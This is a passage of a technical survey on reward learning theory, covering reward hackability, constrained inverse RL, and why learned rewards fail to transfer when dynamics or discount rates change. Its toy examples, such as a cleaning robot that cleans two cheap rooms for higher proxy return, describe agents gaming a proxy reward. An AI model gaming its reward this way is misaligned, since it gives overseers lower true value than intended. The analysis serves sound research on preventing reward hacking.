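For optimality equivalence, the corresponding argument works only if C contains a policy with zero regret. By the κ bound, a policy with zero regret under one reward also has zero regret under the other. The best policies in C are then the zero-regret ones, which are the same for both rewards. If every policy in C has some regret, the argument fails, and the two rewards can have different best policies in C, as they do for the agent that cannot distinguish x from y.

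A shared optimum still settles some comparisons between imperfect policies, even though it doesn't determine the sizes of the advantage gaps. If one policy makes every mistake at most as often as another, and at least one mistake less often, it is better under all rewards with that optimum. If each policy makes some mistake more often than the other, which one is better depends on which of those rewards is used. For example, "always left" is wrong only in y and "always right" is wrong only in x, so a shared optimum doesn't determine which is better. Both are better than going right in x and left in y, which is wrong in both states.

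An agent that fully optimizes the learned reward within its policy class therefore makes a mistake only if avoiding it would mean making another one more often. But it can get the tradeoff between mistakes badly wrong.

In a small environment, a developer can check whether C contains an optimal policy by comparing the highest learned return in C with the highest learned return over all policies. This doesn't require knowing the true reward. For the agent without a sensor, the two returns are 1.5 and 2, so C contains no optimal policy and the shared optimum guarantees nothing about the policy the agent chooses.

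### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study how two rewards can disagree within a given set of policies. They call rewards R₁ and R₂ *hackable* relative to a policy set Π and an environment if Π contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of rewards is unhackable on a policy set Π if no switch between policies in Π raises the return under one reward while lowering it under the other. Ties do not count as disagreement, so one reward in an unhackable pair may rank two policies equally where the other ranks one higher. A reward is trivial on Π if all policies in Π have the same return under it. The definition of unhackability makes no assumption about how training moves through the policies.

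The paper illustrates this with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. The true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy, the reward that the robot optimizes, is 1 for each room. Under both rewards, the only optimal choice is to clean all three rooms. But cleaning the attic and the bedroom has a higher proxy return than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1) and a lower true return (2.5 against 3), so the pair of rewards is hackable. This doesn't affect a robot that can clean the whole house, but if the battery lasts only for the kitchen or for the other two rooms, the robot will clean the attic and the bedroom and get the lower true return.

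If the kitchen is worth 2 instead of 3, any two rooms are worth more than any single room, and the proxy and true rewards are unhackable as long as the robot chooses rooms without randomizing. They become hackable again if it can randomize. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2. Switching to a policy that always cleans the attic, and adds the bedroom half the time, raises the proxy return to 1.5 but lowers the true return to 1.75.

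#### Sets that contain an open set

The effect of randomization is a special case of the paper's main theorem. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, the set also contains every policy with slightly different action probabilities. If Π contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on Π rank all policies in Π the same way.

The proof uses the fact that expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. The occupancy measures of an open set of policies fill a solid region of the polytope. If we pick a point in this region, the points with the same J₁ form a flat surface through it, and so do the points with the same J₂. If the two surfaces cross, some nearby points have higher J₁ and lower J₂ than the point we picked, so the pair is hackable. The surfaces of an unhackable pair must therefore coincide, which means that J₂ is a multiple of J₁ plus a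 constant. The multiple must be positive, because zero would make R₂ trivial and a negative number would reverse the ranking.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result using gradients. Unless the gradients of the two returns point in the same direction at every policy, some small policy change raises one return and lowers the other.

Two rewards with the same optimal policies but different orderings are therefore hackable relative to every policy set that contains an open set. They cannot agree on the open set, because the linear relation between J₁ and J₂ would then extend to all policies and make the rewards ordering equivalent. Nor can all policies tie under just one of them, because it would then not have the same optimal policies as the other.

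Skalse, Howe and colleagues apply the theorem even to some very small sets of policies, including those whose return is within ε of the maximum, for any positive ε, and those that are nearly deterministic. Two rewards that share only their optimal policies therefore rank some pair of policies differently even among near-optimal policies.

A safety constraint usually cuts off part of the polytope and leaves a solid region, so the theorem applies. It does not apply to the agent that cannot tell x from y. This agent must go left with the same probability in both situations, so if we plot the two probabilities as coordinates in a square, its policies cover only the diagonal. A network with fewer than |S|(|A| − 1) weights also covers no solid region. The paper gives examples of infinite policy sets without an open subset, some of which allow unhackable pairs beyond the obvious ones and some of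 which do not.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* addresses the diagonal case. If the occupancy measures of all policies in a set lie on one line, a non-trivial reward can rank the policies in only two ways, one the reverse of the other. A learned reward that distinguishes between these policies therefore ranks them either correctly or in exactly the reverse order.

#### Finite sets

Finite policy sets are the exception. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that for any reward R₁ and any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial R₂ that is unhackable with respect to R₁ but ranks the policies differently. To find R₂, one changes R₁ continuously into −R₁, avoiding trivial rewards, and stops as soon as two policies that R₁ ranked differently become tied. At that point the ranking has changed, but no comparison has been reversed.

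The original theorem requires only two policies with different occupancy measures, which is not quite enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition that the occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. For example, if the policy set contains only "always left" and "always right", any second reward ranks them in the same order as the true reward, in the opposite order, or equally, in which case it is trivial. This minor correction leaves the theorem intact for the set of all deterministic policies in a typical environment.

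For the four deterministic policies in the table, a suitable R₂ gives 2 for going left in x and 2 for going right in y. The policies then return 2, 1, 1 and 0, which ties the two constant policies but reverses none of the true reward's rankings. However, the theorem guarantees only that such an unhackable reward exists. The learned reward in the example has the same optimum but is hackable on these policies. Even the unhackable reward does not protect an agent that cannot tell x from y, because both constant policies earn 1 and the agent may settle on "always right".

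#### How much hackability matters

The paper describes its definition of hackability as "arguably too strict". Two rewards are hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference in return is tiny or no training algorithm would ever find those policies. In the noisy sensor example, the agent's policies fill a solid region of the square at any accuracy between 50% and 100%, so the true and learned rewards are hackable relative to that set of policies. Yet above 75%, an agent that fully optimizes the learned reward chooses the best policy it can represent.

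The requirement is much weaker when the policy set is very small. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a reward is not hackable relative to a set of two policies, the reward's own optimal policy and a fixed reference policy. This rules out a bad result from replacing one policy with the other, but it does not cover the policies that training passes through in between.

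Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude that developers must limit the set of possible policies or control optimization to prevent reward hacking, unless they avoid optimizing rewards. Limiting the policies is sensible if it removes those that score too high under the learned reward. But when the learned and true rewards share an optimal policy, limiting the policies can cause reward hacking. The cleaning robot behaves perfectly under the proxy until the weak battery prevents it from cleaning all three rooms.

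### When the demonstrator is restricted

Restrictions can also affect the expert whose demonstrations the reward is learned from. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) analyzes experts who maximize their reward plus a term such as an entropy bonus, while keeping their expected cost below a known limit.

In the simplest example, one state has two actions with rewards 0 and 2, and the expert may take the second action at most 75% of the time. Without this limit, the expert would take it 88% of the time, and an observer could work out from that frequency that its reward is exactly 2 higher. With the limit, the expert takes it 75% of the time, as it would for any reward difference of at least ln 3 (about 1.1), so the demonstrations give only a lower bound on the difference.

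In general, adding any positive multiple of a binding constraint's cost to the reward does not change the expert's behavior. The expert has a stronger incentive to incur the cost, but already incurs as much of it as the limit allows. This ambiguity is in addition to potential shaping and, unlike shaping, can change the ranking of policies.

If the developer ignores the constraint and infers a reward directly from the expert's behavior, the learned reward includes the effect of the constraint. In the example, the inferred reward difference is 1.1, which reproduces what the expert does. But if the developer later lifts the limit, an agent trained on this reward still takes the second action 75% of the time instead of 88%.

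Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a gridworld with 36 cells, two of which gave a reward, and two regions that the constraints allowed the expert to visit only rarely. They gave the learner the expert's exact occupancy measure, which ruled out sampling error, and measured the resulting loss per step, including the entropy bonus. When the learner ignored the constraints and could assign a reward to any cell, its loss was 0.01 with the constraints in place and 0.59 after they were removed. A learner that took the constraints into account lost 0.0017 after they were removed. That loss almost vanished when this learner could assign rewards only to cells on the boundary of the grid, because no such reward can be made up of shaping and constraint costs.

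If the learned reward could differ from the true one only by shaping, changing the constraints would do no harm, because shaping preserves the ordering of all policies, including those the new constraints permit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the reward also has to work under small changes in the dynamics, the learner must meet a stricter condition and identify the reward up to a constant.

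### When a limited agent needs a different reward

Work on the *optimal reward problem* challenges the assumption that the true reward is the best one to give an agent. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues introduced the framework, which separates the reward the designer uses to evaluate the agent from the internal reward the agent learns from. For a particular agent and environment, the optimal internal reward is the one that leads the agent to the highest return under the designer's reward.

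Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-designed internal reward can compensate for an agent's limitations. The 2014 survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* suggests that a different reward can sometimes make up for part of what an agent cannot observe.

A restricted policy class cannot produce this benefit by itself. If an agent always finds the best policy in its class, the true reward already gives it the highest true return that the class allows. The agent that cannot tell x from y, for example, earns 1.5 with the true reward, and no other internal reward could make it earn more. A different internal reward can help only if the agent fails to find the best policy in its class, perhaps because it explores too little or looks only a few steps ahead.

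In that case, a reward with the wrong ordering can lead to better behavior than the true reward. The softmax agent with β = 1 in the three-action example earned 9.73 when it was given the true reward (10, 9, 0). The reward (10, 0, 0) has the right optimum but ties two actions that differ greatly in value. Given this reward instead, the agent would choose the second action much less often and earn almost 10 under the true reward.

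But someone has to find such a reward, and the search relies on the designer's own reward to evaluate the results. According to *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, the first paper on the framework used an exhaustive search through a set of candidates. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced this with a method that adjusts the internal reward while the agent is running. A developer who has only a learned reward would have to use it as the evaluator. A shared optimal policy does not make it suitable for this, because the search compares the imperfect policies that a limited agent produces. The resulting internal reward would also be specific to one agent, which might need a different one if it had a better sensor or more time to plan.

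## What goes wrong when the dynamics or the discount rate change

If a learned reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, stopping early or restricting the policy class does little harm. This is no longer guaranteed when the transition dynamics or discount rate change. Rewards that produce the same ordering can differ by S′-redistribution, potential shaping and positive scaling, and only scaling is harmless under all dynamics and discount rates. S′-redistribution preserves the reward's average over next states, which depends on the transition dynamics. Potential shaping terms cancel along a trajectory only if the agent uses the same discount rate as the shaping formula.

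Both kinds of change are common. The dynamics change when a reward is learned in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's, an example Skalse and colleagues mention. The discount rate changes if the people who supplied the data weigh the future differently from the agent that later uses the reward. Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioral research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, in which case no single rate γ describes them.

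### Two rewards that agree only on slippery ground

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a gridworld that wraps around at the edges, so an agent that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. The agent can go up, down, left or right. On slippery ground, an agent that chooses right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other actions are just as imprecise. On dry ground, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses.

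The reward for a step depends only on the direction in which the agent actually moved. These two reward functions fit the example:

| Actual move | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

On slippery ground, choosing right earns 1 on average under R₁ and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under R₂. Under both rewards, choosing left earns −1 on average and choosing up or down earns 0. Every policy therefore has the same return under R₁ as under R₂, so we cannot distinguish the two rewards using demonstrations on slippery ground. On dry ground only straight moves occur, and for those R₂ = −R₁, so the best policy under one reward is the worst under the other.

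Even a small change in the dynamics can also reverse the ranking completely. Suppose the ground dries slightly, so that the probability of moving straight rises from 33.3% to 34% and the probability of each diagonal falls to 33%. Let R₂ now give −199 for moving right and 101 for each diagonal to the right, with the opposite signs on the left. On the old ground, choosing right still earns (−199 + 202)/3 = 1. On the new ground it earns 0.34 × (−199) + 0.66 × 101 = −1 under R₂ but still 1 under R₁, so the two rewards rank the choices in opposite orders. A smaller change in the dynamics requires larger rewards to cause a reversal, but demonstrations on the old ground don't limit how large the rewards can be.

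### What data from one environment leave open

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result (Theorem 4.2). Let R₁ be any reward, τ₁ the old dynamics and τ₂ the new ones, and choose any target number L(s, a) for each state and action. Then some reward R₂ differs from R₁ only by S′-redistribution under τ₁ and has an average of L(s, a) under τ₂ wherever the two dynamics differ.

A short argument shows why. For each state and action, the rewards R₂(s, a, s′) for the possible next states have to satisfy two linear equations:

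Σ τ₁(s′ | s, a) · R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ τ₁(s′ | s, a) · R₁(s, a, s′)

Σ τ₂(s′ | s, a) · R₂(s, a, s′) = L(s, a)

The first equation keeps the old average, and the second sets the new one. Two different probability distributions each sum to 1, so neither can be a multiple of the other. The equations are therefore independent and always have a solution.

If the dynamics change for every state and action, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can be equivalent to any reward in the new environment. This holds for all data that can be computed from a Q-function, including demonstrations by optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximizing experts.

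Skalse and Abate also show that if a data source cannot detect S′-redistribution under τ₁, and τ₂ differs from τ₁ at all, the data cannot guarantee that the learned reward has even the same optimal policies as the true one under τ₂ (Theorem 52). A second result uses the STARC distance, which reaches its maximum of 1 when two rewards have opposite orderings. For every true reward and any change in the dynamics, however small, the rewards that fit the same data include pairs whose distance under τ₂ is 1 or arbitrarily close to it, even if the change affects only one action in one state (Theorem 53).

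The two-room robot example shows how a change in one room can affect behavior in the other. Suppose the learned reward is −30 for a failed attempt to leave room A and +30 for a successful one. Half of all attempts fail, so the average is still 0. Someone then repairs the door so that every attempt succeeds. *Shuttle*, which always tries to move, now has a learned return of 40, compared with 36 for *Settle*, which goes to room B and stays there. An agent that optimizes this reward keeps leaving B to collect the 30 again, although nothing about B has changed. Its true return is 0, whereas *Settle* would have earned 6. If the learned reward were instead +30 for failure and −30 for success, the robot would never leave A after the repair, and its true return would be 2.

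If we replace 30 with larger and larger numbers, these two learned rewards approach exactly opposite orderings in the repaired building. Theorem 53 concerns the distance between two such rewards, so it doesn't imply that a particular learned reward is at distance 1 from the true one. But if two candidates are at distance 1 from each other, the true reward must be at least 0.5 away from one of them, and we can't tell which from the data.

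The same problem can arise even if the agent stays in the same environment. An algorithm that infers a reward from behavior needs a model of the environment in which the demonstrator acted. Skalse and Abate show that if the model's dynamics or discount rate is slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be very far from the true one.

These are worst-case results, and an algorithm biased toward small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose −199 and 101. But rewards with ordinary values can fail too.

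### A reward that contains the old solution

Let Δ_old(s, a) be the advantage gap of action a in the old environment, under the true reward. Suppose the learned reward is simply the negative of this gap, whatever the next state:

R_adv(s, a, s′) = −Δ_old(s, a)

This reward is ordering equivalent to the true one in the old environment. We construct it by using the old optimal value function V* as the potential for shaping, then replacing each reward with its average over the next states, which is an S′-redistribution. Skalse and Abate use the same method, with the value function of any policy, to put rewards in a standard form before comparing them (Proposition 39).

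Now let the agent optimize R_adv under any new dynamics and any new discount rate γ₂. An action that was optimal in the old environment has a reward of 0 wherever it leads, and every other action has a negative reward. No policy can therefore have a positive return. A policy that takes an old optimal action in every state has a return of exactly 0 from every state, so the new optimal value function is 0 everywhere. It follows that

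Q*_new(s, a) = −Δ_old(s, a) + γ₂ · 0 = −Δ_old(s, a)

R_adv is 0 for the old optimal actions and negative for all others. The optimal policies under R_adv are therefore exactly the old ones in every environment with the same states and actions, even if those policies now lead to disaster.

For the robot, R_adv is −1 for staying in A, −10 for leaving B and 0 for everything else. Suppose the door gets worse, so that 90% of attempts to leave A fail. Under the true reward, leaving A is worthwhile only if more than 20% of attempts succeed, so the robot should now stay in A. The table compares R_adv with a reward that uses the same potential without the averaging.

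| Reward function | Stay in A | Fail to leave A | Get from A to B | *Settle*, old door | *Stay put*, old door | *Settle*, worse door | *Stay put*, worse door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1.09 | 2 |
| Shaped with V* | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2.91 | −2 |
| R_adv | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

All three rewards rank *Settle* above *Stay put* with the old door. With the worse door, the true reward and the shaped reward both favor *Stay put*, but R_adv still favors *Settle*. Shaping alone does no harm here because the shaped reward depends on where the robot ends up. Each failed attempt loses 2, and failures are now more frequent. R_adv instead gives every attempt 0, the average of the two outcomes when they were equally likely. This makes the old door's failure rate a fixed part of the reward, so a robot that optimizes R_adv would keep trying to leave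 even if the door never opened.

R_adv is also easy to learn by accident. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, the ratio of two action probabilities reveals the gap directly:

Δ_old(s, a) = (1/β) · log(maxₐ′ π(a′ | s) / π(a | s))

A learner could compute R_adv from this formula without knowing the dynamics or the discount rate. The result would explain the demonstrations perfectly, and its values would be no larger than the demonstrator's advantage gaps.

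One reason to learn a reward instead of copying the demonstrator's behavior is that the agent may cope better with unfamiliar situations, which Skalse and Abate mention as a benefit of IRL for imitation. An agent that optimizes R_adv does not get this benefit. The developer also can't detect the problem from the learned return, because the robot at the worse door achieves the highest learned return possible.

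### A different discount rate

Skalse and Abate use a three-state environment to show what happens when only the discount rate changes. The agent starts in s₀ and can go to s₂ directly or through s₁. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, and the detour gives 0 on the first step and 2 on the second. With γ₁ = 0.9, the detour has a discounted return of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it is the better choice.

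Shaping this reward with a potential of 100 in s₁ and 0 elsewhere gives the first step of the detour a reward of 0.9 × 100 = 90 and the second a reward of 2 − 100 = −98. At the old discount rate, the detour is still worth 90 − 0.9 × 98 = 1.8. But if the agent uses a rate of 0.91, the detour is worth only 90 − 0.91 × 98 = 0.82, and the agent takes the direct route. Under the true reward, the detour would be worth 1.82 at this rate.

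Potential shaping can give an agent a reward of 90 now and take away 100 one step later. These cancel out at a discount rate of 0.9, but for an agent that cares slightly more about the future, the later loss outweighs the gain.

We can calculate the effect for any environment by splitting the shaping term into two parts:

γ₁ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂) · Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential shaping at the new rate γ₂, which preserves the ordering. The remaining term is a bonus of (γ₁ − γ₂) · Φ(s′) for arriving in state s′. In the example, this is (0.9 − 0.91) × 100 = −1 for arriving in s₁, which accounts for the drop from 1.82 to 0.82. Since the potential can be any function, the learned reward could end up with any bonus for any state. If the change in the discount rate were a thousand times smaller, a potential a thousand times larger would produce the same bonus.

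Skalse and Abate prove that if data cannot detect potential shaping at rate γ₁, they cannot guarantee the right optimal policies at any other rate (Theorem 54). As with a change in the dynamics, the rewards that fit the data include pairs whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1 (Theorem 55). The theorems require only that the agent's actions affect the next state in at least one state. If they never do, the agent's actions do not change the arrival bonuses, and the discount rate does not affect which actions are optimal.

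R_adv fails in the opposite way, because behavior under it does not change with the discount rate. If an impatient demonstrator always took a small reward immediately, a patient agent trained on R_adv would do the same, even if it could get far more by waiting.

Sometimes this is what the developer wants. A developer might lower the discount rate only to make training easier and hope that the optimal behavior stays the same. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation on the incentives of optimal agents, includes a way to "transfer incentives across discount rates". For a reward that depends only on the state, one can preserve the optimal policies by keeping the old optimal values V* fixed and adjusting the reward to fit them:

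R₂(s) = V*(s) − γ₂ · maxₐ E[V*(S′)]

V* then satisfies the Bellman equation for R₂ at the new rate. The optimal actions are still those that lead to the highest average V*, so the optimal policies are unchanged.

The ordering of the other policies can still change. The adjustment multiplies every advantage gap by γ₂/γ₁, but a policy's regret also depends on how late its mistakes happen. Suppose the discount rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9. One policy makes a single mistake with a gap of 1 on the first step, and another makes one with a gap of 1.5 on the second step. At the old rate, their regrets are 1 and 0.75. At the new rate, the gaps grow to 1.8 and 2.7 and the regrets become 1.8 and 2.43, so the second policy is now worse than the first.

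### Agreement about lotteries

A reward that remains correct under new dynamics has to satisfy a stricter condition than ordering equivalence. Call a probability distribution over trajectories a lottery. Two rewards are *lottery equivalent* if, for each state s, they rank all lotteries over trajectories that start in s the same way. If G₁ and G₂ are the discounted sums of rewards along a trajectory, this means that

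E_D[G₁] ≥ E_D′[G₁] exactly when E_D[G₂] ≥ E_D′[G₂]

for every pair of lotteries D and D′ from the same state. In any environment, a policy produces such a lottery from each start state. Lottery-equivalent rewards therefore rank policies identically under all dynamics, including dynamics that depend on the past as well as the current state.

Skalse and Abate write this relation as ORD-star and prove that two rewards are lottery equivalent if and only if they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling (Proposition 86). S′-redistribution is no longer allowed, which rules out the second reward in the gridworld and, in general, R_adv.

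The proof resembles the standard derivation of utilities from choices between gambles. Among all trajectories from a state s, one has the highest return under R₁ and one has the lowest. Any other trajectory is exactly as good as a lottery that yields the best one with some probability p and the worst one otherwise. Both rewards must agree on p, so the two returns are related by G₂ = c · G₁ + b(s) for some positive c. The return of a trajectory is its first reward plus γ times the return of the rest, so

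R₂(s, a, s′) = c · R₁(s, a, s′) + b(s) − γ · b(s′)

which is scaling by c combined with shaping by the potential −b.

Lottery equivalence still depends on the discount rate, because G does. The two rewards in the loan example differ only by shaping, so they are lottery equivalent at a discount rate of 0.9 but not at 0.91. Positive scaling and adding a constant are the only changes to a reward that are safe for every true reward, all dynamics and all discount rates.

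If only the dynamics change, lottery equivalence is a slightly stronger condition than necessary. Skalse and Abate give an example in which all rewards are 0 except those for taking action a₁ in state s₁. Under R₁, the reward for that action is 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and 0.5 if it moves to s₂. R₂ swaps these two values. R₁ and R₂ are not related by shaping and scaling, yet they rank all policies the same way under any fixed dynamics.

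This is because an agent can choose how often to take a₁ in s₁, but not where the action leads. The next states have the same probabilities each time, so the action has the same average reward. If it can lead to s₁ or s₂, this average is positive under both rewards, and a policy is better the more often it takes a₁ in s₁, with earlier times counting more. If it can lead to neither, all policies tie. A lottery, by contrast, can consist entirely of trajectories that stay in s₁. The disagreement would therefore matter to a developer choosing between two environments, such as two designs for a building, but not to an agent acting in one of them.

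Sharing optimal policies under all dynamics is a weaker condition still. Suppose that in every state an agent has at least one ordinary action, with a reward between 0 and 1, and two destructive actions, with rewards of −10 and −20. Let γ = 0.5. The agent can guarantee a return of at least 0 by always choosing ordinary actions, and no policy can have a return above 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. The return from taking a destructive action is therefore at most −10 + 0.5 × 2 = −9, even if the action leads to the best possible future. This is less than 0, so neither destructive action is optimal under any dynamics.

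If a learned reward swaps the −10 and the −20, it has the same optimal policies as the true reward in every environment. But it ranks the two destructive actions in the wrong order, so a softmax agent would choose the worse one more often. Even a perfect record of optimal behavior in all environments would not reveal the error. At a discount rate of 0.99, this argument applies only to actions with a reward below −99, because a bad first step can then be worth taking if it leads to much higher rewards later.

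### Changes of dynamics that leave optimal actions intact

Some changes in the dynamics are harmless, and *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) describes which ones. Most work on reward learning holds the dynamics fixed and varies the reward. Batra instead holds the reward fixed, compares two transition kernels (another name for transition dynamics) with the same discount rate, and asks when they lead to the same optimal actions for every reward of a given type.

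For rewards that depend on the next state, almost any change to the transition kernel changes the optimal actions for some reward. If every state has at least two actions, every change does. The proof, like S′-redistribution, relies on being able to vary an action's reward across next states without changing its average under the old kernel. If an action's next-state probabilities change, one can choose rewards for its next states that average 0 under the old kernel and 1 under the new one. With all other rewards at 0, every action is optimal under the old kernel, but this action is strictly better than its alternatives under the new one. A change can preserve the optimal actions for every reward only if it is limited to states with a single action, and only if rewarding visits to those states would never affect which actions are optimal anywhere.

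Rewards that depend only on the state and action permit more. For an environment with n states, write τ(s, a) as a row of n probabilities. Batra proves that two kernels have the same optimal actions for all such rewards if and only if

τ₂(s, a) = [τ₁(s, a) + (1/γ) · (L_s − e_s)] · L⁻¹

Here L is a single invertible n × n matrix whose rows each sum to 1, L_s is its row for state s, and e_s is a row with a 1 in position s and 0 elsewhere. The matrix converts old values into new ones, so V₂ = L · V₁ for every policy.

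Take an environment with two states and γ = 0.5, and let p be the probability that an action leaves the agent in its current state. If we replace every p with 0.9p + 0.15, we get a kernel of this form, as long as no p exceeds about 0.94. A p of 0.2 becomes 0.33, for instance, and a p of 0.8 becomes 0.87. The choice between two actions now has 10% less influence on the next state. But the agent also tends to remain longer wherever it is, which increases the difference in value between the states. For a policy with rewards r_A and r_B in the two states, that difference is

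V(A) − V(B) = (r_A − r_B) / (1 − γ(p_A + p_B − 1))

The change multiplies the denominator by 0.9, so the difference grows by a factor of 1/0.9. This exactly offsets the loss of influence, so no advantage gap changes.

Such exact compensation is rare. With n states and m actions in each, a transition kernel has mn(n − 1) free parameters. If all its probabilities are positive, the harmless changes near it form a family with only n(n − 1) dimensions. For ten states and four actions, that is 90 dimensions out of 360, so a randomly chosen change would almost certainly not be harmless.

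Repairing the robot's door is not a harmless change either. In an environment with two states, a harmless change has to scale the influence of every choice by the same factor, but the repair increases the robot's influence in A and leaves it unchanged in B. The repair therefore changes which actions are optimal for some rewards. It does not change them for the robot's true reward, because *Settle* is optimal whenever more than 20% of attempts to leave A succeed. A developer would need to know the true reward to work out this threshold.

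Together with R_adv, this theorem gives an exact limit on transfer for rewards that depend only on the state and action. Suppose the learned and true rewards have the same optimal actions in the old environment. If the change in dynamics belongs to the harmless family, neither reward's optimal actions change, so they still agree. Otherwise, some true reward's optimal actions change. The R_adv constructed from that reward fits the old data equally well but keeps its old optimal actions, so the two rewards now disagree. Data from the old environment can therefore guarantee the right optimal policies for all true rewards only if the old policies are still optimal, and in that case the developer could have copied the demonstrator.

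This argument does not apply to rewards that depend only on the state, because such a reward cannot differ between actions and so cannot usually represent R_adv. More changes in the dynamics are also harmless for these rewards. Batra gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, in which action b is always more likely than action a to lead to state 1. Under the first kernel, b leads to state 1 with probability 60% from state 0 and 50% from state 1, while a does so with probability 20% from state 0 and 30% from state 1. Under the second, the probabilities are 50% from either state for b, and 40% from state 0 and 20% from state 1 for a. No matrix L relates these two kernels, so their optimal actions differ for some rewards that depend on actions. But for every reward that depends only on the state, the optimal actions are the same under both kernels. Action b is optimal if state 1 has the higher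 reward, a is optimal if state 0 does, and both are optimal if the rewards are equal.

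## When a learned reward does transfer to new dynamics

The impossibility theorems about new dynamics and discount rates are worst-case results. They cover all rewards, of any size, that depend on the state, action and next state, and assume that the data come from one environment. A learned reward can transfer if the developer can rule out some of these rewards in advance or watch the demonstrator in a second environment.

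Most of the positive results assume an entropy-regularized demonstrator, who maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus. The learner can then infer the differences in value between actions from the demonstrator's action probabilities. If the learner knows the temperature, which sets the weight of the bonus, it also knows the scale of the reward.

### Restricting what the reward can depend on

S′-redistribution is impossible for rewards that depend only on the state and action, so, as Skalse and Abate point out, their theorems about new dynamics no longer apply. But the learned reward can still differ from the true one by the average of a shaping term over next states:

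R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s)

This average depends on the dynamics under which the demonstrator acted. R_adv, the reward from the previous section that contains the old solution, has this form, with the old optimal value function as the potential. Restricting the learner to rewards on states and actions therefore does not exclude R_adv.

Removing shaping as well requires a narrower class of rewards. Skalse and Abate give the example of rewards for a single transition. They add that a restriction helps only if the class contains the true reward and the algorithm always returns a reward from that class.

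A more common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. Two such rewards can differ by averaged shaping only if, in each state, E[Φ(S′)] is the same for all actions, because otherwise their difference would depend on the action. In the robot's two-room building, staying in A gives an average potential of Φ(A), and trying to leave gives (Φ(A) + Φ(B))/2. These are equal only if Φ(A) = Φ(B), in which case shaping just adds a constant. Demonstrations in this one building would therefore determine a state-only reward up to a constant, and that reward would transfer to all dynamics and discount rates.

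However, the robot's true reward is not state-only, since staying in B gives a reward of 6 and leaving B gives 0. A state-only reward affects behavior here only through the difference between the two rooms' rewards. The demonstrator's behavior consists of two probabilities, that of leaving A and that of leaving B, so in general no state-only reward explains both.

Fixing a normalization also narrows the class. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) choose an "anchor" policy and specify its average reward in each state. For example, if the developer knows that moving has a reward of 0 in both rooms, demonstrations in the old building determine the robot's whole reward.

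A normalization chosen for convenience can produce a reward that fails under new dynamics. Suppose the developer follows a standard convention and assumes that the rewards for the two actions in each room average 0. The learned reward is then 0.14 for staying in A, −0.14 for trying to leave A, 3.71 for staying in B and −3.71 for leaving B. These rewards fit the old behavior perfectly. But if the door gets worse, so that only 10% of attempts to leave A succeed, the learned return is 0.42 for trying to leave and 0.29 for staying. The robot therefore keeps trying to leave and gets a true return of 1.09, although staying would give it 2.

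Hao and colleagues take the normalization as given and study how to estimate the best behavior in a new environment from limited data. The usual approach estimates the reward first and then uses it to solve the new environment, so errors from the first stage pass directly to the second. They instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the first-order effect of one such error, although sampling noise remains. Their guarantee requires the old data to cover the states and actions that matter in the new environment. They report that experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agree with the theory.

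### Adversarial IRL

Adversarial IRL trains two models against each other. A discriminator estimates whether a step came from the demonstrator or from the agent, and the agent learns to make its steps indistinguishable from the demonstrator's. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) use a discriminator of the form

D = eᶠ / (eᶠ + π(a | s))

where π is the agent's policy and f is a function that the discriminator learns. Once the agent matches the demonstrator, D is 1/2 everywhere and f equals log π(a | s). This is R_adv again, in its entropy-regularized version. An agent that optimizes it, with the same entropy bonus, reproduces the old policy under any dynamics.

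To obtain a reward that transfers, Fu, Luo and Levine split f into a state-only reward g and a shaping term with potential h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

After training, the method keeps g and discards h. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, one solution is that g equals the true reward and h equals its optimal value function. This solution is unique up to constants if the dynamics are *decomposable*. Call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked.

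The condition works because any error in h must be the same for all states that can follow a given state. Otherwise g could compensate only by depending on the action. If all states are linked, the error is the same everywhere, so g can be wrong only by a constant.

A ferry that must cross a river at every step violates the condition. From any dock on the left bank it can reach only docks on the right bank, and vice versa, so no link connects the two banks. The learned reward can be too high on one bank by any amount without changing the ferry's behavior. If the ferry is later allowed to stay on one side, that error could determine what it does.

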